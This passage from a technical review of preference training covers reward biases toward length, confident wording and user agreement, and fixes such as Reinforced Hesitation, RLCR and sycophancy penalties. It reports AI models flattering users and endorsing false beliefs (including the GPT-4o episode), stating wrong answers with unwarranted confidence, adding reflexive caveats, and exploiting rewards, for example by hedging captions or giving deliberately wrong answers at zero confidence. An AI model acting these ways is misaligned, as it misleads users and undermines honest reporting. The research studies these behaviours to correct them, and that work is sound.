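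|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% | 58.6% | 254 |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 58.9% | 244 |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% | 62.2% | 174 |

*For DPO, each reward model relabelled the same 8,000 pairs. GPT-4 judged the final answers against those of the starting model.*

The fitted curve reduced overall accuracy only slightly, but it made the reward model worse at recognising good answers that were longer. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the model could no longer use length as a shortcut. Some of the decline could be a real loss, since people sometimes choose a longer answer because it is more thorough, and the researchers acknowledge that true preferences may depend on length. The higher win rate supports their view, and Gemma2-9B, another open model, showed a similar but smaller gain.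 However, GPT-4 was the only judge.

ODIN's results vary between studies. Zhao and colleagues found that it performed about as well as an ordinary reward model or somewhat better. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt it on a smaller model, it halved answer length but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%. The two groups used different models, data and training algorithms, so it is unclear which of these explains the different results.

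### Length terms in direct methods

In DPO, developers put the correction into the loss. Park and colleagues subtract α times the answer's length from the reward and repeat the derivation of DPO. This gives

−log sigmoid(β × h + α × (winner's length − loser's length))

where h, as before, is the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the odds of the winner against the loser. If the winner is longer, the length term already accounts for part of its victory, and training changes the model less. If the winner is shorter, training changes the model more.

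With this term, answers stayed much closer to the starting length, though they still grew slightly. For the same β, the win rate rose a little on dialogues and fell a little on summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. The benefit was clearer among models with the same average answer length. Plain DPO kept answers that short only with a large β, which also limited other improvements. The length term allowed a smaller β, and win rates were close to 20% higher on dialogues and 15% higher on summaries.

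Other methods change how the loss uses an answer's log-probability, which is a sum over tokens and so depends on the answer's length. SimPO, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a variant of DPO without a reference model, normalises for length, so two answers with the same average log-probability per token count equally. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes another way to reduce length's effect on the loss, and reports better performance with answers 10% to 40% shorter.

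### Why removing the bias does not set a length

These corrections either subtract a fixed penalty per word or try to make the reward independent of length. In the previous section's word-count example, the best length is 250 words, the starting model's answers average 150 words, and the faulty reward rises by 0.01 per word. A penalty of α per word changes the slope to 0.01 − α, but the reward is still linear in length.

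| Penalty per word | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 250 | 400 |
| 0.006 | 170 | 190 | 250 |
| 0.01 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 0.012 | 140 | 130 | 100 |

*Mean length in words after training.*

A penalty of 0.006 gives the best length at β = 0.1, but it leaves answers too short at the larger values of β. A developer can tune the penalty until the average length looks right, but must tune it again after changing β or the starting model. With a penalty of 0.01, the slope is zero, so answers stay at 150 words, 100 too few, however strongly the developer optimises. Any larger penalty makes them shorter than they were before training.

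The same corrections can damage a reward that was already right. Suppose the reward model had learned the judges' true utility, which peaks at 250 words. A penalty of 0.006 per word would move the peak to 190 words. A method that removes only the correlation between length and reward, as ODIN aims to do, would remove the linear part of the utility. That correlation is 0.94 in the starting model's answers, even though the reward contains no bias. The remaining reward would peak at 150 words because that is the average length of the answers in the data. Subtracting a curve fitted to reward against length would remove the whole peak and leave no preference about length.

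Training with a reward that doesn't depend directly on length can still change how long answers are. If answers score higher when they include a worked example or an important warning, the model will need words to add it, and if filler lowers the score, the model may cut it. Length then follows from content, which is what developers want if judges prefer longer answers only because they contain more information. But the reward includes no penalty for taking up the reader's time, so a model could keep adding useful but minor points long after most readers would have stopped reading.

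A single correction for length also applies to every prompt, even though some answers are too long and others too short. Suppose a model writes 80 words when asked for a capital city, where 10 would do, and 300 words when asked to explain the causes of a war, where 800 would be better. A stronger length penalty improves the first answer and worsens the second, while a weaker one does the reverse. If the reward ignores length, both answers tend to keep the lengths the model learned from worked examples before preference training.

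## Does preference training make models too sure of themselves, and can a reward fix it?

Preference training can make a model sound sure of answers that are likely to be wrong, because judges and reward models tend to give lower scores to expressions of doubt, even when the doubt is justified. Rewards that depend on whether an answer is correct can fix much of this overconfidence. They have worked on mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions, but they need answers that someone can check. They teach a model to abstain or to give an accurate confidence figure, but this may not teach it to word its answers well.

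### No single level suits every answer

Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 50% chance on the other 40, so it should get about 77 right. If it claimed to be 77% sure of every answer, it would be calibrated, but it would be too hesitant about the 60 easy questions and too sure about the 40 hard ones, and users could not tell which answers to check.

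Making every answer more cautious would help on hard questions but hurt on easy ones. Developers could choose a reasonable length for each type of request, but the right level of confidence may differ greatly between two requests of the same type, depending on what the model knows.

### How a mild preference becomes near-uniform confidence

Suppose a model words half its answers confidently and hedges the rest. Suppose also that judges who see both wordings of an answer pick the confident one 60% of the time, whether or not the answer is true. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the confident wording then scores higher by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405, and training multiplies the odds of confident wording by exp(0.405 / β).

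| β | Share of answers with confident wording after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.25 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

These shares are the same for true and false answers, because the judges' choices did not depend on truth.

Preference labels can favour confident wording on wrong answers even when judges notice some of the errors. Suppose judges who notice an error pick the hedged wording 60% of the time, while those who miss it choose as before. If they notice a third of errors, the confident wording of a wrong answer still wins 53% of the time, and training at β = 0.1 raises its share from 50% to 79%. The labels favour hedging on wrong answers only if judges notice more than half of the errors. In the experiment on answer length described earlier, professionals accepted most wrong answers that were very short or very long.

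Even judges who noticed every error would not produce the right level of confidence, because the model does not know which of its answers are wrong. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the confident wording's average advantage is

p × 0.405 − (1 − p) × 0.405 = (2p − 1) × 0.405

Training then favours confident wording whenever p is above one half. In the first section's example, where a confident error did a lot of harm, confident wording was best only when p was above five sixths. With pairwise labels, the threshold depends on how consistently judges prefer one wording to the other, which may have little to do with how much an error harms the user.

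### What people reward

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an assertive tone hides mistakes. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, or to use simpler or more complex language. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the answers, a second marked errors and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error.

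The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Across all 1,500 answers, rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, and the cautious answers received the lowest quality ratings. This correlation does not show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since good answers may also seem more assertive.

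Preference pairs give more direct evidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) searched four preference datasets for expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure", and of certainty, such as "I'm certain". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. Judges chose hedged texts and emphatic texts each 9% less often than plain ones, so they disliked doubt but did not favor emphasis.

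Arena voters also disliked hedging only mildly, with hedged answers winning 48% of the time, but strong optimisation could amplify this preference. At β = 0.1, it would reduce the share of hedged answers from 50% to 31%. The analysis did not separate justified from unnecessary hedging, so it can't show whether voters punish both equally.

### What automated judges reward

Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on these datasets by having it score the openings of possible replies to a question asking for a country's capital. Plain openings such as "The answer is" averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. If these are Bradley-Terry scores, the gap between plain and hedged openings implies that judges would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, a far stronger preference than in the training data. However, the replies stopped before naming a city, and the reward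 model may score complete answers differently.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models on complete answers. They took pairs of answers from a benchmark for reward models and made copies of each answer that ended with a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred the high-confidence copy, even for answers the benchmark marked as worse. The two copies differed only in their stated confidence, so their content can't explain the preference.

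General-purpose models acting as judges can have a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested judges that decided whether an answer was right by comparing it with a reference answer. Adding expressions of doubt to correct answers from GPT-4 should not have affected the verdict, but it lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on them from 95.0% to 47.8%. The much larger Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Expressions of certainty also lowered accuracy, though by less.

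Human judges in the same study were not misled by the wording. This is consistent with the preference data, because these judges rated only correctness, while people who label preference pairs judge the whole answer and may find hedging unhelpful. The automated judges were all from 2024 or earlier, and the effect was smaller in the larger model, so current judges may be less sensitive to hedging on questions with a reference answer.

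Developers can also introduce the bias through written instructions. In *Kimi K2 Technical Report*, Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025) describe the rubrics that an AI critic used to score answers during Kimi K2's training. Kimi K2 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The rubrics were partly meant to discourage flattery and self-praise, but the developers warn that the rubrics "may favor responses that appear confident and assertive", even on ambiguous or subjective matters.

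The developers expect the model to overstate its certainty at times because the rubrics prohibit disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single, decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. They do not measure how often this happens. This bias would persist even if the critic applied its instructions perfectly.

### How well confidence matches accuracy

Models from 2023 often expressed certainty about wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, using 49 prompts, most of which asked the models to express how certain they were. Answers expressed with certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers expressed with doubt and 25% for guessing. The wording was therefore some guide to whether an answer was right.

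The researchers also compared models from different stages of training. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version trained on worked examples used more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the RLHF version used more expressions of certainty. Llama 2 base models and their chat versions differed in the same way. These were finished models whose training may have differed in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference labels.

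Leng and colleagues found that preference-trained models also gave higher confidence scores. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, models trained only on worked examples gave a wide range of scores, while the preference-trained versions mostly gave scores near the top of the range.

A model can become more confident without becoming worse calibrated if its accuracy also rises. To measure calibration error, researchers often group answers by stated confidence, then average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Leng and colleagues write that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. Calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B, while for Mistral-7B it rose in most comparisons, usually only slightly.

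Newer models have also failed to become more cautious when errors carried larger penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested eleven leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, on school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. They told the models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, and raising the penalty changed little.

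With a 10% error rate and a penalty of 100, always answering loses 9.1 points per question on average, so never answering would have scored better. This failure can't be blamed on preference training alone, because many of these models had also gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. That training usually gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same reward of zero, so guessing never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it.

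Two reviews of earlier work suggest that a model's wording is still a poor guide to its reliability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes models as hedging little because they favour decisiveness, and cites a 2023 experiment in which stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good the explanation was. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes expressions of confidence and doubt as frequent but poorly matched to the model's certainty. The reviews differ on how much models hedge, but even a model that hedges often could be hedging on the wrong answers.

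### When models hedge too much

Too much doubt can also harm users. Zhou and colleagues tested this with a quiz about the capitals of little-known countries. An imaginary AI assistant suggested each answer, and participants chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up earned nothing. Each version of the quiz had 25 participants and 50 rounds, with feedback after every round.

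| Assistant's wording | Average in rounds 1–20 | Average in rounds 21–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong answers worded confidently in the first 20 rounds | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers hedged in the first 20 rounds | 66% | 98% |

*Outside these five answers, wording matched correctness. With matched wording throughout, participants averaged 97% over the whole quiz.*

Misplaced doubt did more harm at first, but participants recovered once the wording became reliable. After misplaced confidence, they were still doing worse 30 rounds later. The samples were small, and the researchers left out the lowest-scoring fifth of participants. Still, this is direct evidence that errors in either direction do harm, and that an assistant should match its wording to its reliability instead of keeping to a moderate tone.

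Rewards can encourage excessive caution too. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to write detailed image captions, with another AI model as the judge. When the judge gave each caption a single overall score, the captions became much shorter, made fewer false claims and left out more of what was in the image. A model can also avoid definite errors by writing "possibly" or "A or B" about things that are clearly visible.

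To prevent this, the researchers had the judge compare each caption with a reference caption, check every difference against the image, and count hedging as an error wherever the image was clear. They then multiplied the reward by

exp(−c × max(0, number of hedging phrases − free allowance))

where c sets the strength of the penalty and the free allowance depends on the caption's length. If c were 0.1, for example, five phrases beyond the allowance would cut the reward by 39%. Training with the new rewards kept captions longer and left out fewer facts than training with a single score. But the two approaches differed in many respects, so this result does not isolate the effect of the hedging penalty.

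The allowance leaves room for legitimate doubt, but it depends on the length of the caption rather than the clarity of the image, even though a blurred photograph may justify ten hedges where a sharp one justifies none. The check against the image handles this better because it penalises a hedge only when the judge thinks the model should have been sure. Hedging also differs from vagueness, one of the features that Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models to avoid, because a hedged claim can still be specific.

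Some users think current models have become too cautious. In *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Horn (2026) complains that models from OpenAI and Anthropic add caveats or minor disagreements by reflex, even when a plain yes or no would be right. Horn's example is Claude Opus 5.5 calling a literal claim wrong but a weaker version of it plausible. Horn suggests that the causes may include training against sycophancy and rewards for sounding sophisticated.

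The post is one user's observation, with no count of how often this happens or how often the caveats were justified. Even if Horn is right, the same models may be overconfident elsewhere. A model could add needless caveats to opinions and still state an obscure date too confidently.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

If developers can check answers, they can make the reward depend on them. Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation. It gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

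p − λ(1 − p)

This is above zero only when p is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With λ = 3, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The threshold is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 99% for λ = 100. With λ = 0, abstaining never scores higher than guessing.

Mohamadi and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. With no penalty for errors, the model answered nearly every puzzle and got about 15% wrong. With an error penalty of λ = 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained selectively, on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

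They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from a standard mathematics dataset.

| Penalty used in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Average score if an error costs 1 | Average score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | close to 0% | 0.77 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 0.60 | 0.35 |

*The average scores, and the figures marked "about", follow from the study's reported rates.*

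A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors and lowered the share of right answers by only one percentage point. A penalty of 10 removed most of the remaining errors, but also about a quarter of the original right answers, which is worthwhile only if errors are very harmful. No single model was best at every penalty. The researchers also trained one model to adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. It became only slightly more cautious as the penalty rose, and it did worse than models trained for a particular penalty.

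Training could still make a model abstain too often. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 20 abstained every time, which always scores zero. The model trained with λ = 10 would have averaged 0.56 under the same penalty of 20, so always abstaining was not the best policy. The reward was correct, but training failed to find the better policy.

During training with λ = 10, abstention on the easier puzzles also rose to 97% before falling back to about 10%. Stopping training at that peak would have produced a model that answered almost nothing.

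### Rewarding accurate stated confidence

Abstention gives the model only two options. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead ask for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and check whether the answer is right. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used to grade predictions.

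If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²]

= p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)]

= p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, stating 50% or 90% gives 0.45, and stating 100% gives 0.40. The highest average reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

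A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best average score. Squaring the distance between q and c makes this rule proper. If the penalty were the plain distance, the average reward would be q(2p − 1), and the model would do best to report complete confidence whenever p was above one half and zero confidence whenever p was below it.

The squared error also rewards confidence that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. In the geography example, a model that claimed 77% confidence every time would earn 0.59 per question on average, while one that claimed 95% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones would earn 0.64.

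The reward needs both parts. A model trained only on the Brier score could give a deliberately wrong answer, state zero confidence and receive a perfect score. Adding the reward for correctness removes this incentive, but the fix doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. If a logarithmic score replaced the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would still earn a higher expected reward than an honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that the Brier score and other suitably bounded rules avoid this problem.

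The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they removed some or all of the necessary information so that the model would sometimes have good reason to doubt its answer.

| Model | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, six other tasks | Calibration error, six other tasks |
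|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with confidence from a separate trained model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated calibration error on the training task with little loss of accuracy. Training for correctness alone improved calibration on that task but worsened it on others. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR cut calibration error on mathematics tests from 0.26 to 0.10, while accuracy stayed about the same.

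Asking the model to think about its uncertainty explains only part of the improvement. The same prompt lowered the correctness-only model's calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the written analysis of its uncertainty.

Calibration was weaker on unfamiliar tasks, where stated confidence was off by 21 percentage points on average (an error of 0.21). The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, even though its confidence in them should have added up to no more than 100%.

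RLCR shows that a reward with a peak, like the true curve in the word-count example, can limit a trait without a KL penalty. Damani and colleagues trained without one, and the model did not drift to complete confidence or complete doubt.

In principle, well-calibrated confidence scores could replace Reinforced Hesitation, because a developer could discard any answer whose confidence fell below a threshold suited to the task. But Mohamadi and colleagues found in their mathematics experiments that models trained for a particular penalty scored higher than an RLCR-style model whenever errors were penalized.

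### When there is no answer key

Reinforced Hesitation and RLCR require a way to check whether each answer is right. Checking is easy for arithmetic but hard for a prediction about next year or advice on whether to change jobs. Leng and colleagues developed two methods that use preference labels or rewards instead.

Their first method retrains the reward model. For each preference pair, it teaches the model to prefer high stated confidence on the winning answer and low stated confidence on the losing one. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses it. It removes the confidence score from the answer, finds the reward r for what remains, and compares this with a running average of recent rewards, a. The final reward is

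r + 2(r − a)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If an answer's reward is above average, higher confidence raises the final reward; if it is below average, higher confidence lowers it. The table shows the effect on Llama3-8B when it answered without first writing out its reasoning.

| Calibration error | Common sense | Common misconceptions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
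| Before preference training | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.861 |
| Ordinary preference training | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.884 |
| Retrained reward model | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.839 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.046 | 0.349 | 0.803 |

Both methods improved calibration on all three tests and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary preference training. But the models remained badly overconfident in mathematics. They got fewer than one in eight problems right, while their average stated confidence was still about 90% or more.

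Neither method gives the model an incentive to state intermediate confidence. The adjusted reward is linear in s, so it is always highest at s = 1 for an above-average answer and at s = 0 for a below-average one. The retrained reward model learns to score high confidence higher on winning answers and low confidence higher on losing ones, but nothing in its training ties a stated 70% to being right 70% of the time. Calibration improved because the models became less confident on weak answers, but optimising the adjusted reward further could push confidence to the extremes.

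The labels are also unreliable, because winning a comparison or getting an above- or below-average reward doesn't establish whether an answer is correct. If the reward model gives higher scores to long or flattering answers, these methods will teach the language model to be more confident when it gives such answers.

### From a confidence figure to good wording

An answer can sound too sure even when the model's internal confidence is perfectly calibrated. In *The Polite Liar*, a philosophical argument about how language models express knowledge, DeVilling (2025) imagines a model that answers 50 trivia questions with an internal confidence of 70%. It gets exactly 35 right, so its confidence is calibrated, but it states every answer without hedging. A user who sees only the text has no warning that three answers in ten are wrong.

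This concern is realistic because people treat an answer that doesn't mention certainty as a confident one. In another test by Zhou and colleagues, participants saw only the openings of an assistant's answers. They were willing to rely on nearly 90% of the plain openings, about the same share as for emphatic ones, but chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. RLCR scores the confidence figure that follows an answer, not the answer's wording. If an app hides the figure, the user may gain nothing from the training.

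Developers could convert the figure into words, using flat statements above 90% and a qualifier such as "probably" between 60% and 90%. But intermediate phrases are the hardest to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that people varied widely in how far they relied on wording between clear certainty and clear doubt. One reader may take a phrase to mean 60% while another takes it to mean 85%.

A more direct approach is to base the reward on how confident an answer sounds. Damani and colleagues describe earlier work in which a second model, the listener, estimates the speaker's confidence, and the reward depends on that estimate. If the squared-error reward used the listener's estimate as q, an answer stated without hedging but with a 70% chance of being right would lose reward, even if the model reported 70% elsewhere. This would work only as well as the listener matched real readers, and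 it would still require checkable answers. It would also score only the first answer, so a model could score well and then abandon a right answer when the user objected.

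## Does agreement with the user run away, and can it be overcorrected?

Preference training can make a model agree with users far too readily, but it doesn't always, and some models develop much of this tendency before preference training begins. Developers can also overcorrect. Training a model to resist pressure often makes it less likely to accept good evidence, and tests that measure only sycophancy don't detect this.

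Agreement is more like confidence than length, because the right response depends on whether the user is right. Suppose 100 users each state a belief and 70 of them are right. A model that agrees with 70 users chosen at random has the right overall rate of agreement, but endorses 21 of the 30 false beliefs and disputes 21 of the 70 true ones. It is both sycophantic and stubborn, and making it agree less often with everyone would make it less sycophantic but more stubborn.

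### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

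Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI launched it, a decision it now describes as wrong. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

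The A/B test was a poor safeguard because, like the new reward signal, it largely measured what users liked at the time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This fits the month-long experiment on relationship-seeking, in which the appeal of warm models faded. However, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures. Because several changes arrived together, we can't tell from this episode how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

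A few months later, users had the opposite complaint. Many found GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, too cold. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback* reports that OpenAI soon made the model more personal and had it use phrases such as "good question" more often. The company said it found no increase in flattery in internal tests, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised settings to let users adjust the style.

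This sequence resembles the oscillation in the word-count example, but it doesn't show that the same mechanism caused it. GPT-5 was a new model, not another round of training on the April version of GPT-4o. Its tone changed because OpenAI responded to complaints, whereas the swings in the example come from fitting a new reward each round. None of these accounts places the two models on a common scale, and different users may have complained each time. The complaints also concerned different traits. GPT-4o agreed too much, while GPT-5 sounded cold, and a model's warmth can vary independently of how readily it agrees.

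### When optimisation amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimising a reward makes a model agree more often with false beliefs. Take a prompt in which the user states something false. Let A be 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it. Under the KL-regularised solution, the average of A after training is the starting average of A × exp(r / β), divided by Z, the starting average of exp(r / β). Subtracting the original average of A gives

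change in the share of agreeing answers = Cov(A, exp(r / β)) / Z

The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r / β). If p is the starting share of agreeing answers, the right-hand side equals

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. Agreement rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

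Suppose a model endorses a false belief in 20% of its answers, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges then prefer the agreeing answer 62% of the time. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 29% at β = 1, 65% at β = 0.25 and 97% at β = 0.1. If the correcting answers score 0.5 higher instead, the share falls to 0.2% at β = 0.1, so neither reward makes the model stop at a sensible level.

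When p is close to zero, there is little agreement to amplify, so a model that is confident in its answer is partly protected. Strong optimisation can still overcome this protection. In the same example, a model that initially agrees in one answer in a thousand ends up agreeing in 13% of answers at β = 0.1.

With weak optimisation, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on the mean reward gap, which is the average score of agreeing answers minus that of correcting ones. Stronger optimisation gives more influence to the highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the direction. Suppose that correcting answers all score 0, while 90% of agreeing answers score −1 and the other 10%, perhaps the most charming ones, score 1. The mean gap is −0.8. Agreement falls from 20% to 13% with weaker optimisation (β = 1) but rises to 58% with stronger optimisation (β = 0.25). A developer who tested only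 weak optimisation would conclude that this reward reduces sycophancy.

The gap comes from the judges' preferences. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if the Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences exactly, the mean gap is positive when the average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer to a correcting one are positive. This can happen even when a dataset covers both sides of every debate, because judges may reward answers for siding with whoever wrote the prompt. They may do so because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that rewards become more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. They have not tested this, but ChatGPT users do both when they give an answer a thumbs-up.

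### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in publicly available reward models. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, either a tentative wrong answer or an objection such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

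The correction therefore earned a higher reward on most prompts, and optimisation should make the model more truthful there. To test this, the researchers split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with an instruction-tuned model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on the others. They had measured the gap on another model's answers, so the prediction carried over between models. This is good evidence that the sign of the gap predicts whether sycophancy rises or falls. The 30% to 40% figure is a less certain guide to ordinary use, because the model wrote the answers under instructions to agree or disagree, and people don't always include a mistake with their question.

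The same mathematics gives a correction. On prompts where the user is wrong, developers can subtract a penalty from the score of every agreeing answer:

λ = max(0, β × log(m₁ / m₀))

Training with this penalty gives the model closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained model, among all models that agree with the false belief no more often than the starting model did. In the first example, λ is 0.5 at every β, and agreement stays at 20%. In the second, no penalty is needed at β = 1, but λ must be 0.43 at β = 0.25.

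The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but doesn't remove what the model started with. It also requires developers to know when a user is wrong. Suppose a model agrees with a correct user 80% of the time, and the reward is the same whether or not it agrees. Wrongly penalizing that agreement by 0.5 at β = 0.1 would cut it to 3%.

Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty but did not train a model with it. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. They also warn that optimisation could exploit the agreement detector's errors, for example by favouring responses that imply support for a belief without stating it.

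### Does sycophancy start with preference training?

Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, but testing this requires models from before and after each training stage. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test three small open models whose developers had released a version from every stage. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question as a user's rebuttals grow more forceful. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. The third measures excessive validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing in replies to requests for advice.

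Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied two of the same models in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* and reached a different conclusion. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected in eleven ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. The table combines their figures for OLMo 3 with the results from *Don't Blame The Preferences*.

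| Model | Test | Base model | After worked examples | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Short objections | – | 12% | 32% | about the same |
| OLMo 3 7B | Escalating rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Opinions | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Escalating rebuttals | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
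| Tülu 3 8B | Opinions | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Advice | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Escalating rebuttals | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Opinions | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B | Advice | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |

*Higher figures mean more sycophancy. The short-objection rates come from Blank and colleagues.*

On the three benchmarks in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, models trained only on worked examples already scored at least 92% as high as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. The largest later increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

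Yang, Zehr and colleagues looked for the source by measuring how strongly each training dataset activated a direction in the models' internal representations that they had linked to sycophancy. Worked examples and preference data activated it to a similar degree, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many worked examples. This comparison may understate the effect of preference data, because DPO learns from the difference between two answers, and in all three models the preferred answers activated the direction more than the rejected ones. Preference labels may also have contributed indirectly, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote many of the worked examples.

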